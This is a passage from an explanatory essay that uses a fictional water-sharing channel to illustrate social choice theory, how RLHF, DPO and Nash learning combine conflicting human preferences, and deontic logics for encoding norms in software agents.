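Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it treats a household that slightly prefers equal turns the same as one that would lose its crop without them. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen (1970) extended the framework to include utilities and worked out which ways of combining them are possible under different assumptions about how far they can be compared between people.

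Suppose the following numbers show how well each household would do under each rule, on a scale that means the same for everyone:

| | E | N | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 households that rank E, N, S | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Each of the 2 households that rank N, S, E | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Each of the 3 households that rank S, E, N | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Sum for all nine | 43 | 47 | 28 |
| Worst-off household | 2 | 1 | 1 |

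There is now no circle. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total benefit, would choose crop need because two families gain so much from it, even though seven of the nine households prefer equal turns. Someone who follows John Rawls in giving priority to the worst off would choose equal turns. The extra information makes a choice possible, but the households still have to decide whether to maximise the total benefit or protect whoever does worst.

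Sen also proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough if the strengths can't be compared between people. Suppose the two families that want crop need had used a scale half as long and reported 6, 1.5 and 1. Their preferences are the same, but the sums become 41 for E, 35 for N and 25 for S, and equal turns win. The engineers would need some way to tell whether one family's 12 represents a preference twice as strong as another family's 6.

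People can also grade the options as "good", "acceptable" or "bad". Grades give more information than rankings but do not require anyone to add up utilities. The group can then rank the options by their median grade. This method meets suitably reworded versions of all five conditions, a possibility Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview. However, it depends on people using the words in roughly the same way. If one family calls a rule "bad" when they lose an hour of water and another does so only when the rule ruins them, a problem much like Arrow's returns.

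### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few assumptions about risk lead to adding up utilities. His theorem concerns lotteries, such as a 50% chance of equal turns and a 50% chance of seniority. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries fit expected utility theory. This means that one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average, weighted by probability.
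2. The group's preferences, or those of an impartial observer judging on its behalf, fit the theory as well.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For the nine households,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + a₉U₉ + b

where W is the group's utility, each U is one household's, the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant.

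The third premise implies that the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on the nine households' utilities. The first two imply that each household's utility for a fifty-fifty lottery between two outcomes is the average of its utilities for those outcomes, and that the same is true of the group. For other odds, the average is weighted by the odds. The function that turns the households' utilities into the group's must therefore preserve averages, which means it has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

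The premises as stated allow the weights to be unequal, zero or even negative. If the group must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive. Equal weights require assuming that the households deserve equal treatment and that their utilities are on comparable scales. The result does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi uses information about attitudes to risk and takes one set of preferences at a time, without requiring consistency between different sets.

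Harsanyi saw the result as support for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of people's well-being. The main objection, which Sen pressed, is that the U's represent choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being. Suppose two households are cautious about risk, so that their choices between lotteries maximise the expected square root of their well-being. One plan gives each household a well-being of 9, and another gives one household 25 and the other 0. A utilitarian would choose the second plan, because its total well-being is 25 rather than 18. But a group that followed Harsanyi's formula with equal weights would choose the first, because its utilities add up to 6 rather than 5.

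Defenders of Harsanyi answer that the risks people will take for something are the best measure of how much good it does them. That may be true, but it is a claim about well-being that needs an argument beyond the theorem.

Peter Diamond (1967) objected to the second premise. Suppose one hour of water is left, enough to save either of two families' crops, and the families are equally deserving. If saving either crop is equally good for the group, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the water to the first family. Many people would consider the coin toss fairer. If a group cares about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, its preferences may not fit the second premise.

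### Agreeing on the reasons but not the conclusion

Groups also have to judge facts and give reasons. In *Social Choice Theory*, List therefore includes judgements, along with votes, preferences and welfare, among the things a collective procedure can combine.

Imagine that the channel has a council of three. Its bylaws allow it to suspend seniority if, and only if, some junior household would otherwise lose its crop and the senior households can spare the water. The members vote as follows:

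| | Would a junior household lose its crop? | Can the senior households spare the water? | Suspend seniority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for suspending seniority and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed this problem in the 1980s for courts in which several judges decide a case together. Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it as the "discursive dilemma". In 2002 they proved that, for questions linked like these, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of answers from each member, treat the members alike, apply the same rule to every question using only the members' answers to that question, and always give the group a complete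 and consistent set of answers.

If the council voted only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, it would suspend seniority even though two of its three members oppose doing so. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would keep seniority in force but have trouble explaining the decision to a family that lost its crop. Two members think the crop was not safe and two think there was water to spare, so the council could not give either a safe crop or a lack of water as its reason.

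This makes it risky to say that a group holds a value. Someone who read the council's votes on the reasons might conclude that it values saving crops over respecting old claims, but someone who looked only at its decisions would conclude the opposite. A controller could learn either priority, depending on which records its engineers gave it.

List and Pettit argue that a group can have judgements of its own if it has some way of keeping them consistent, and that most of its members may then reject its view on a particular question. On their account, counting the members who care about equality is not enough to tell whether the council does. One would also have to know how it reaches its decisions and whether it stands by them in later cases.

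### Who counts, and who decides who counts

Somebody chose to ask these nine households, and to ask them for rankings. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who want an AI system to act on society's views must first choose whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers can't leave these choices to the system, because its answer would depend on whom it consulted and how. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which men had to vote for.

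Standing, Baum's word for whose views count, can decide the outcome on its own. If the three families that favour seniority have moved to the city and lose their vote, equal turns beat each of the other rules by 4 to 2 and the circle disappears. If votes go by area of land and those three families own most of it, seniority wins. Farm workers, villagers further downstream and whoever will farm the land in fifty years have no say in either case. Baum also considers standing for many others, including animals and AI systems. If AI systems had votes, someone could copy one many times and outvote everyone else.

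People's views vary with the method used to measure them. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would also drive fast, while one that asked her how people ought to drive would save energy. Likewise, a household might argue at a meeting for equal turns with the water, then take extra at night. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people discount future gains and losses. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future is worth more than the present, to infinity, at which it is worth nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in method.

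Some AI researchers hope to avoid such inconsistencies by working out what people would want after careful reflection. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a very advanced AI would do this for humanity as a whole. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

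Designers can choose a method of combining people's views without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. If the controller adjusted the gates after every complaint, it would give more influence to the families that complain most.

Baum concludes that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by deferring to society. He also finds that the idea that people should have a say in what affects them only weakly supports such deference, since it doesn't settle who should have a say or how much.

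One can accept most of this without giving up on votes. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree that combining people's views only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, and they warn that it can hide them. But they do not reject it, and they think that where people disagree about moral principles, the best available option is a procedure that states its assumptions, allows scrutiny and remains open to revision. The households could publish the list of voters, the question and the counting method, and let anyone challenge them, including people who are not on the list.

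People can also state demands on the procedure precisely. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, represent a decision as an input, a rule and an outcome, and sort people's demands by which of these they concern. "Every household has an equal vote" is about the rule, and "no family goes without water" is about the outcome. Nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the council met the first demand. Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that some combinations of demands can be used to pick an outcome in every case, even though no single rule satisfies them in all cases. So it is worth checking the demands against each other before promising to meet them all.

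Even an open process needs somebody to draw up the first list of voters. But it matters in practice whether a farm worker can find out that she is not on the list and ask to be added. Seth Baum's argument works well against designers who claim to be neutral, but less well against those who admit that they have made choices and let other people change them.

### From a vote to a norm

Suppose the households follow this process fairly, and the controller computes that equal turns win on Borda scores. If the controller does not announce the result, no household has any new reason to expect that the others will keep to their turns, or that the others think it should keep to its own. The vote has therefore not created a social norm by Bicchieri's definition.

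Announcing the result to the households helps, but it may not be enough, because five of them also know that most of the group preferred seniority to equal turns. If they regard the Borda count as a trick, they may expect one another to ignore the result. A family that keeps to its turn only if it expects two in three of its neighbours to do so will not be reassured that only four of the nine households put equal turns first.

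But if all nine households agreed beforehand to accept the result, and each saw the others agree, a household that wanted seniority has reason to believe that its neighbours will comply and that they think it should too. Under those conditions it can prefer to keep to its turn, even if it likes equal turns no better than before. Agreement on the procedure can therefore do more to establish a norm than a large majority for one of the options.

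A norm can also survive when no member prefers it. The custom of not irrigating on Sundays would lose a secret ballot 9 to 0, but if the controller told nobody the result, every household would still keep its gates shut the following Sunday.

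## How training on human feedback combines conflicting judgements

People also disagree about how a chatbot should answer, so the companies that train one have to combine their judgements, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list RLHF among the machine-learning systems that amount to voting rules, often unexamined ones. Under ideal conditions, RLHF ranks answers as the Borda count would.

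Suppose the nine households ask a chatbot how to share their water, and it can recommend equal turns (E), crop need (N) or seniority (S). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey how the training works. On the channel it would go as follows:

1. Engineers take a language model that already writes fluent answers and have it produce several answers to the same question.
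2. People known as raters look at two answers at a time and pick the better one.
3. The engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers.
4. They adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

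P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and a lot if it scores much lower. The model assumes raters are interchangeable, so any disagreement between them counts as noise. Even if they disagree because they want different things, the same calculation still produces a score for every answer.

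In the fourth step, the engineers maximise the average reward minus λ times the distance between the new and the old behaviour, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. With a fully flexible language model, the solution is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(y)/λ)

A smaller λ weakens the penalty, so the language model changes more. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, adjusts the language model from the comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory it produces the same result.

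### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random answer from the pool that raters compare. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give each answer any score ranks the answers exactly by Borda score. Lowell Anderson and colleagues proved this in 2009 for rankings in general, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated it for RLHF.

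The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to it, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. That gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The left side is how often the model predicts that y wins, and the right side is how often y really wins, which is its Borda score. The average over z of σ(t − r(z)) is a function f(t) that is the same for every answer and always rises with t. Since the Borda score of y equals f(r(y)), an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

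On the channel, E wins 11 of the 18 votes in its two contests, while N and S win 8 of 18 each. N and S therefore get the same reward, which we can set to 0. E's reward r must satisfy σ(r) = 11/18, so r = ln(11/7), or about 0.45. The reward model then predicts that 61% of households prefer E to S, but only 44% do. No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, so the model must get at least one contest wrong.

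The fourth step can turn a modest lead into near-certainty. If the chatbot at first recommends each rule a third of the time, with λ = 1 it will recommend E 44% of the time and the others 28% each. With λ = 0.1, the default in the original work on DPO, it will recommend E 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse.

They also note that many developers first replace each set of votes with the majority's choice. The rule then becomes a count of how many contests each answer wins. E, N and S win one each, so all three would get the same reward.

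When the reward does follow the Borda count, it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Suppose five households ranked the rules S, E, N and the other four ranked them E, N, S. A majority would put seniority (S) first, but equal turns (E) would win with 13 points, against 10 for S and 4 for N. Equal turns is arguably a sensible compromise, since no household ranks it last. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland options, and a chatbot trained this way may likewise be inoffensive but not very useful.

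### Near-copies

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers are in the pool. This matters more for chatbots than for elections, because a language model can easily write the same recommendation in several ways. The table shows how adding versions of the seniority answer to the pool affects the original rankings.

| Answers in the pool | E | N | S | Each copy of S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
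| E, N and S | 11 | 8 | 8 | – | E |
| One copy added, which everyone ranks just below S | 15 | 14 | 17 | 8 | S |
| Two copies added, which everyone finds exactly as good as S | 19 | 20 | 17 | 17 | N |

The slightly worse copy gives S nine extra points, because all nine households prefer the original. It gives E only four, because the other five households prefer either version of seniority to equal turns. In the last row, where indifferent households count as half a vote for each version, S and its copies gain less from each other. N beats every version by 6 to 3, so it gains more from each added copy. Any of the three rules can therefore win, depending on how many drafts of one answer the language model wrote, even though the households' preferences among the rules stay the same.

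Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a remedy, described by Halpern and colleagues, that gives an answer less weight in the loss if many similar answers surround it. In the second row, giving S and its copy half weight each would put E first again. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with such weights a near-copy hardly changes the rewards, provided that people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. Somebody still has to define similarity, and people may disagree about it. For example, an engineer may regard two schedules that differ by one hour as copies, while the family that loses the hour does not.

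### When the reward model overrules everyone

A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features of the text instead of giving every answer its own independent score. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if the reward is a weighted sum of these features, training can score answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A. This violates a minimal requirement for voting rules.

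Their counterexample can be adapted to the channel. Suppose the model describes schedules by two features, the water for junior households and the water held back for August. One group of raters wants more of both, while the other wants less for junior households and does not care about August. With some mixes of raters and schedules, the best overall fit is a reward that rises with the first feature and ignores the second. If a schedule is changed to give junior households one hour less and hold back two hours more, the first group likes the change because the two hours gained outweigh the one lost, and the second likes it because junior households get less. The reward still falls, because it depends only on the water for junior households.

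A reward model that copied any one rater's weights would have got this comparison right. But training minimises the total loss, which falls more when the model fits comparisons that are common or involve large differences.

A more complex reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the same failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They also find that the trained reward respects every unanimous preference if the reward and each rater's preferences are weighted sums, the raters are not all identical, and the differences between compared options are equal in length and spread evenly across all directions. Real comparison data are unlikely to be so balanced, but engineers could reweight them or collect more where they are thin.

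Scoring an answer above one that every voter prefers may be a minor concern when the voters are thousands of raters, because they will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training in which each "voter" is a principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Three principles often agree, and it would be strange if an answer that was both less helpful and more harmful than another got the higher score.

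Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far rewards must depart from a weighted sum to rule such results out. They add a correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards match all unanimous and all majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they first drop enough of them to break it. Suppose three schedules score 0, 1 and 2 on the only feature in the model, and people most prefer the schedule that scores 1, followed by the one that scores 2. No weight on that feature can produce this order, but adding 1.001 to the middle score does.

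These corrections exist only for answers in the data, so they can't be applied to new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also train the weighted sum to get fewer of the agreed comparisons wrong. On real deliberation data, the trained sum violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than a standard Bradley-Terry fit. This gain is modest, and the training doesn't provide the guarantee that the corrections do.

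### How much welfare can get lost

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose the nine households compare two schedules, A and B. On a scale from 0 to 1, three households value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other six value A at 0 and B at 0.11. People sometimes pick the option they like less, especially when little is at stake, so suppose the three households almost always pick A and the six pick B three times out of four. On average, A then gets 3 + 6 × ¼ = 4.5 of the nine votes, which looks like a tie, even though A is worth 3 to the households in total and B only 0.66.

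Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this into a general measure. They assume that each person prefers y to z with probability σ(γ × (u(y) − u(z))), where u(y) and u(z) are that person's utilities and γ, which is 10 in the example, measures how reliably people pick what they like better. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

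If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about γ/2. For example, when γ = 10, any method may deliver only about a fifth of the achievable utility. RLHF without a penalty for changing the language model has a worst-case distortion of at least about γ when γ is large, and at most about γ²/4.

With the penalty, the worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially with γ. For example, raters may mostly see two rare answers compared with a third that is very common in the comparison data. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but fits the comparison between the two rare answers poorly. If the language model rarely gives the common answer and the penalty keeps it from changing much, training mainly shifts it between the other two, where the rewards are least reliable.

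These are worst cases, and an ordinary training run may do much better. But the same method is also used outside training. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that it could distort the ranking by testing new and highly ranked models more often.

Collecting slightly more information would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can be enough, under certain conditions, to work out the population's mix of preferences, and the time people take to choose gives some indication of how much they care.

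With estimates of each person's preferences, engineers could also decide openly how to trade them off. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They show that a single list of numbers then summarises everything a trained system does. Multiplying each number by the weight a person gives that feature, and adding the results, gives that person's gain or loss. Engineers can maximise total welfare subject to a limit on how much any household may lose. They can also let people vote separately on each question the system will face, in which case nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Both options require records of who preferred what, but standard RLHF pools everyone's judgements and discards those records.

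### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a score for each answer. They train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how many people prefer the first. It can represent a cycle, because it does not have to place the answers on a single scale. They then look for a policy, meaning a probability for each possible answer, that does at least as well as its opponent against every other policy:

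π* = the policy π that maximises its lowest value of P(π preferred to π′) over all rivals π′

In this game, two players each choose a policy, and each wants people to prefer their answers to the other's. If both play the policy π*, they are in a Nash equilibrium. In practice, engineers approximate this equilibrium by training the language model against versions of itself.

On the channel, E beats N by 5 votes, N beats S by 3, and S beats E by 1. In a cycle of three, the equilibrium policy recommends each answer with probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives E 3/9, N 1/9 and S 5/9. Against a rival who always recommends E, this policy wins by 1 vote when it recommends S and loses by 5 when it recommends N. It recommends S five times as often as N, so its average margin is zero. The same is true against a rival who always recommends N or always recommends S.

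Social choice theorists have known this solution since the 1960s as a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning still reaches it if raters who have no preference choose at random.

Its guarantees are better than those of RLHF. If one answer beats every other by majority, it gets all the probability. Adding exact copies of an answer makes no difference, and neither does adding the slightly worse copy of S in the table, which the equilibrium policy never recommends. Other near-copies can change the result, however close they are to the original. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is never more than about γ/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This bound holds even with a limit on how far the language model may change.

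One drawback is that greater support for an answer can make it less likely. Suppose one of the four households that rank the rules E, N, S had first ranked them N, E, S. The margin of E over N would have been 3, and the equilibrium would have given E a probability of 3/7, or 43%. When this household moves E to the top, the probability of E falls to 33%. N now loses to E by a larger margin, so the policy chooses N less often. Because N is the rule that beats S, the probability of S rises from 43% to 56%.

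Randomness may suit a chatbot that answers many people, since each of the main views will appear in some of the answers. It suits a channel less well, because a social norm depends on people knowing what to expect of each other, and households couldn't know this if the controller drew a new rule every week. The controller would have to draw once, announce the result and keep to it all summer. The most likely result would be seniority, although six of the nine households put another rule first and four put seniority last.

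### The effect of the starting model

The theorems about Borda scores and lotteries mostly concern how a method treats votes, but the finished chatbot also depends on how likely each answer was before training. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) study both factors together in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. They used 1,399 sets of rankings from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, each with about 17 people ranking four answers, and took the starting probabilities from real language models.

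With DPO, adding a rater who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely. In one case, its probability fell from 87% to 27%. This can happen because the new rater also ranks the other answers, which changes their rewards, and very uneven starting probabilities can magnify those changes. It can't happen under a standard probabilistic version of the Borda count, so DPO resembles Borda less than people often assume. When all answers started out equally likely, the effect was negligible. When they didn't, Holliday and colleagues found that, at DPO's default setting, ranking an answer first made it less likely, or ranking it last made it more likely, in about 14–20% of the sets where a single rater could noticeably affect the result. They then trained real models with DPO and saw virtually all the predicted reversals.

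Another problem with Nash learning is that the order of the data matters. Holliday and colleagues split sets of raters into two groups and calculated the result of training on one group after the other. With a weak penalty of 0.01, the order made a noticeable difference in at least 18–21% of all sets. In one case, the model would almost always give one answer if trained on one group first, and almost always a different answer if trained on the other first. On the channel, who gets water in August could depend on whether the engineers surveyed the upstream or the downstream families first.

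The other fault of Nash learning is that an answer can lose probability when a rater ranks it higher. A stronger penalty prevents this, and 0.125 or more is enough if every rater ranks all the answers. Munos and colleagues used 0.008 in their reported results. At 0.01, the fault occurred in about 5% of the sets where one rater could make a noticeable difference.

Holliday and colleagues describe a training variant, Borda-IPO, that fits the language model directly to Borda scores and avoids all three of these faults. It would still be vulnerable to near-copies, as the Borda count always is.

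### Taste, value or norm

All these methods start from records of which of two answers a person preferred, without the person's reasons. Suppose the three households that rank seniority first have different reasons. The first wants the water that its old claim would bring (a taste, in a broad sense), the second respects long-standing claims (a value), and the third goes by seniority only because it thinks its neighbours do and expect it to do the same (a norm).

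If the first household sold its claim, it would probably stop favouring seniority. If the third learned that its neighbours no longer cared about seniority, it might stop too. Neither event would give the second household a reason to change its mind. A reward model trained before these changes would keep giving seniority the same score, and the engineers could not tell from the comparisons which preferences were out of date.

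Raters' choices also do not show which preferences ought to count for more. A rater who thinks that nobody may ever foul drinking water gets one vote against an answer that recommends doing so, the same as a rater who dislikes the answer's tone. One proposal that Halpern and colleagues discuss is to train a separate reward model for each group of raters who make similar choices. This would preserve more of the disagreement, but it would not separate the three households, because their choices are identical.

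Raters often judge only which answer is better, and a more specific question might help. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that asking about a named principle, such as which answer is more harmful, gives raters a clearer target and reduces the influence of tastes such as a liking for flattery. Engineers on the channel could ask which schedule is fairer. That would bring out more of the households' values, although one family may take "fair" to mean equal hours and another equal harvests, and someone would have to decide how much fairness counts against saving water.

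To find a norm, the engineers would also have to ask each household what it expects of the others. Without those answers, a controller could learn that most households like equal turns but not whether any household would close its gate on time.

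## Norms as rules a program can reason with

If the households have already agreed on their rules, engineers can write these into the controller instead of inferring them from people's choices. This is the approach of research on normative multi-agent systems. Such a system consists of software agents, for instance a controller and an automatic gate on each field, plus explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions that apply to them. Two of the channel's norms might look like this:

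| | Turn norm | Announcement norm |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Obligation |
| Condition | It is not the household's turn | The household has taken water out of turn |
| Content | Taking water | Telling the other households |
| Deadline | None | Noon the next day |
| Exception | A flood warning | None |
| Sanction | Loss of an hour from the next turn | Loss of the whole next turn |

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses a common notation for such norms. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory if q holds, and P and F likewise mean "permitted" and "forbidden". The turn norm is F(take | not turn), with the exception P(take | flood warning). Some systems also give each norm an expiry condition, which is one way to handle deadlines.

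The controller's sensors measure gate positions and water levels, so it needs a rule for when those readings count as "taking water". Engineers write such rules as constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context Z". In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager. On the channel, an open gate with at least five centimetres of water behind it might count as taking water, unless the household has reported the gate as broken. Many real disputes would be about this rule, since people who agree that theft is wrong can still disagree about whether a leaking gate is theft.

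With these pieces in place, the controller can enforce the norms by repeating a few steps:

1. Read the sensors and apply the counts-as rules to get facts such as "household 4 is taking water".
2. Find the norms whose conditions hold, and drop those with an exception that applies.
3. Record a violation if someone is doing what a remaining norm forbids, or has missed a deadline.
4. Apply the sanction.

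If the engineers instead locked every gate outside its owner's turn, nobody could break the turn norm, but a household could not open its gate in a flood if the warning system failed. Many designers therefore leave agents able to violate norms. In one architecture that Alcaraz surveys, the program marks actions as forbidden without removing them, so an agent can still choose one when its norms conflict.

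### Chisholm's puzzle

The announcement norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning it applies only to households that have already done something wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives everyday examples, such as having to pay a fine if you return library books late. Any system with sanctions needs these obligations, but they lead to paradoxes in the simplest logic of obligation.

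In standard deontic logic, p is obligatory (Op) if it is true in every acceptable situation, and permitted if it is true in at least one. If "p implies q" and p are both obligatory, then so is q. Axiom D rules out p and its negation both being obligatory, which amounts to assuming that at least one situation is acceptable. If there were none, everything would be obligatory, because any statement about "every acceptable situation" would be trivially true.

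In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't, and in fact he doesn't go. The channel has a similar case. Let t stand for "the household takes water out of turn" and a for "it announces that it has", with ¬ for "not" and → for "implies":

1. The household ought not to take water out of turn: O¬t
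2. It ought to be that if the household does not take water, it does not announce that it has: O(¬t → ¬a)
3. If the household takes water, it ought to announce it: t → Oa
4. The household takes water: t

These four statements seem compatible, but they lead to a contradiction. The household ought not to take water, and it ought not to announce a theft that hasn't happened, so it ought not to announce one (O¬a). But it has taken water, so it ought to announce this (Oa). Together these conclusions contradict axiom D. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the controller could derive any obligation, such as that the household ought to flood the village.

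Rewriting the statements does not help much. If the engineers put the third statement in the same form as the second, O(t → a), it follows from the first alone. Nobody takes water in any acceptable situation, so "if the household takes water, it announces it" is trivially true there, but so is "if the household takes water, it keeps quiet". If the engineers instead write the second statement as ¬t → O¬a, it follows from the fact that the household took water. Either way, one of the household's duties becomes redundant. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses these failures to show students why they need a richer logic, and notes that the same pattern occurs in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

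### Repairing the logic

Standard deontic logic divides situations into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A household that has taken water is already in an unacceptable situation, so the logic cannot express that admitting it is better than keeping quiet.

Lennart Åqvist's conditional logics solve this by ranking situations. O(a | t) then means that a is true in the best of the situations in which t is true. For the channel, the ranking could be:

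1. Nobody takes water out of turn, and nobody announces a theft.
2. A household takes water and announces it.
3. A household takes water and keeps quiet.

Situations with a false confession can be ranked anywhere below the best one. All the duties now hold without contradiction, because the best situation overall contains no announcement, while the best situation in which someone has taken water does contain one.

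That still doesn't settle which duty the household should act on. José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen given what can no longer be changed. The household ought to keep its gate shut while it is still deciding, but by morning the water is on its field, so its duty is then to tell the others.

Some logicians have tried to solve the puzzle purely by attaching times to duties. This works if the theft comes at night and the announcement the next day, but not if both duties apply at the same moment, as in James Forrester's version, where one ought not to kill, but anyone who does ought to kill gently. A similar bylaw for the channel could require a household that takes water out of turn to leave enough for the drinking troughs.

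Another approach uses defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires every duty that a rule produces to be consistent with the known facts. Once the theft is a known fact, the program can no longer reason from "the household ought not to take water" to "it ought not to announce a theft". The engineers would have to make the program record the violation first, because it may otherwise drop the duty that the household broke. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) similarly treats norms as constraints that other rules can pre-empt.

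### When norms conflict

Philosophers use defeasible rules to answer the objection that every moral principle has exceptions. These rules also help with conflicts between norms, where a common policy is that the more specific norm takes precedence. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* gives the example of a dog, Fido, whom you ought not to kill unless he is attacking a child. Likewise, a duty to open the gates during a flood warning would override the general rule about turns.

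Alcaraz contrasts two views on whether overriding a norm also cancels the violation. On the first, a household that opens its gate in a flood has done the best thing available but has still broken the turn norm. On the second, which Alcaraz attributes to Marek Sergot and Henry Prakken, the flood is an exception and the household has not broken the norm. The engineers have to choose between them, because under the first view the household might lose an hour of water for protecting its neighbours' fields.

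Sometimes neither norm is more specific. Suppose another bylaw requires every household to keep its cattle trough full, and a trough runs dry at midnight, when it is someone else's turn. The engineers could rank the norms in a strict order, with the cattle first, so that no number of thefts would count for as much as one dry trough. They could instead give the norms weights, say 5 for the trough and 1 for the turn, and minimise the total weight of the violations. Six thefts would then be worse than one dry trough. Alcaraz also allows ranking the people involved, so that if two stakeholders' arguments defeat each other, the higher-ranked stakeholder's argument prevails.

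### Who decides what counts as wrong

So far the controller has applied the sanctions, but on many channels the neighbours would have to apply them. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, model a legal order without a central enforcer, like those of medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California. They show that collective punishment by ordinary people can be enough to deter wrongdoing, but people have to punish the same acts, which is difficult.

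Clearing silt from the channel takes two people, so a household that steals water needs one partner each spring. The other eight households can punish it by refusing to help, but this works only if all eight refuse. Suppose each of the eight gets 2 if they all refuse and the thefts stop, 1 if it helps the offender, and 0 if it refuses while another household helps. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other seven all refuse is above one half.

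Now suppose that each household judges for itself whether an act was wrong, and that when one household condemns an act, each neighbour has a 90% chance of agreeing. If the neighbours' judgements are independent, the chance that all seven agree is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. This is just too low, so the household helps the offender even though nearly everyone condemns the theft. The other households can make the same calculation, which makes a boycott even less likely.

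A public classification can solve this problem. Suppose a ditch boss announces whether each disputed act was wrongful, and every household expects the others to go by the announcement. When the ditch boss calls an act wrongful, each household expects the other seven to refuse, so refusing brings 2 instead of 1, even if nobody's opinion of the act has changed. In a 2010 draft of the paper, Hadfield and Weingast conclude that law can coordinate enforcement in this way only if its classifications are unambiguous. If the ditch boss announced only that "excessive" taking is wrong, the households would again have to guess how their neighbours understood the word.

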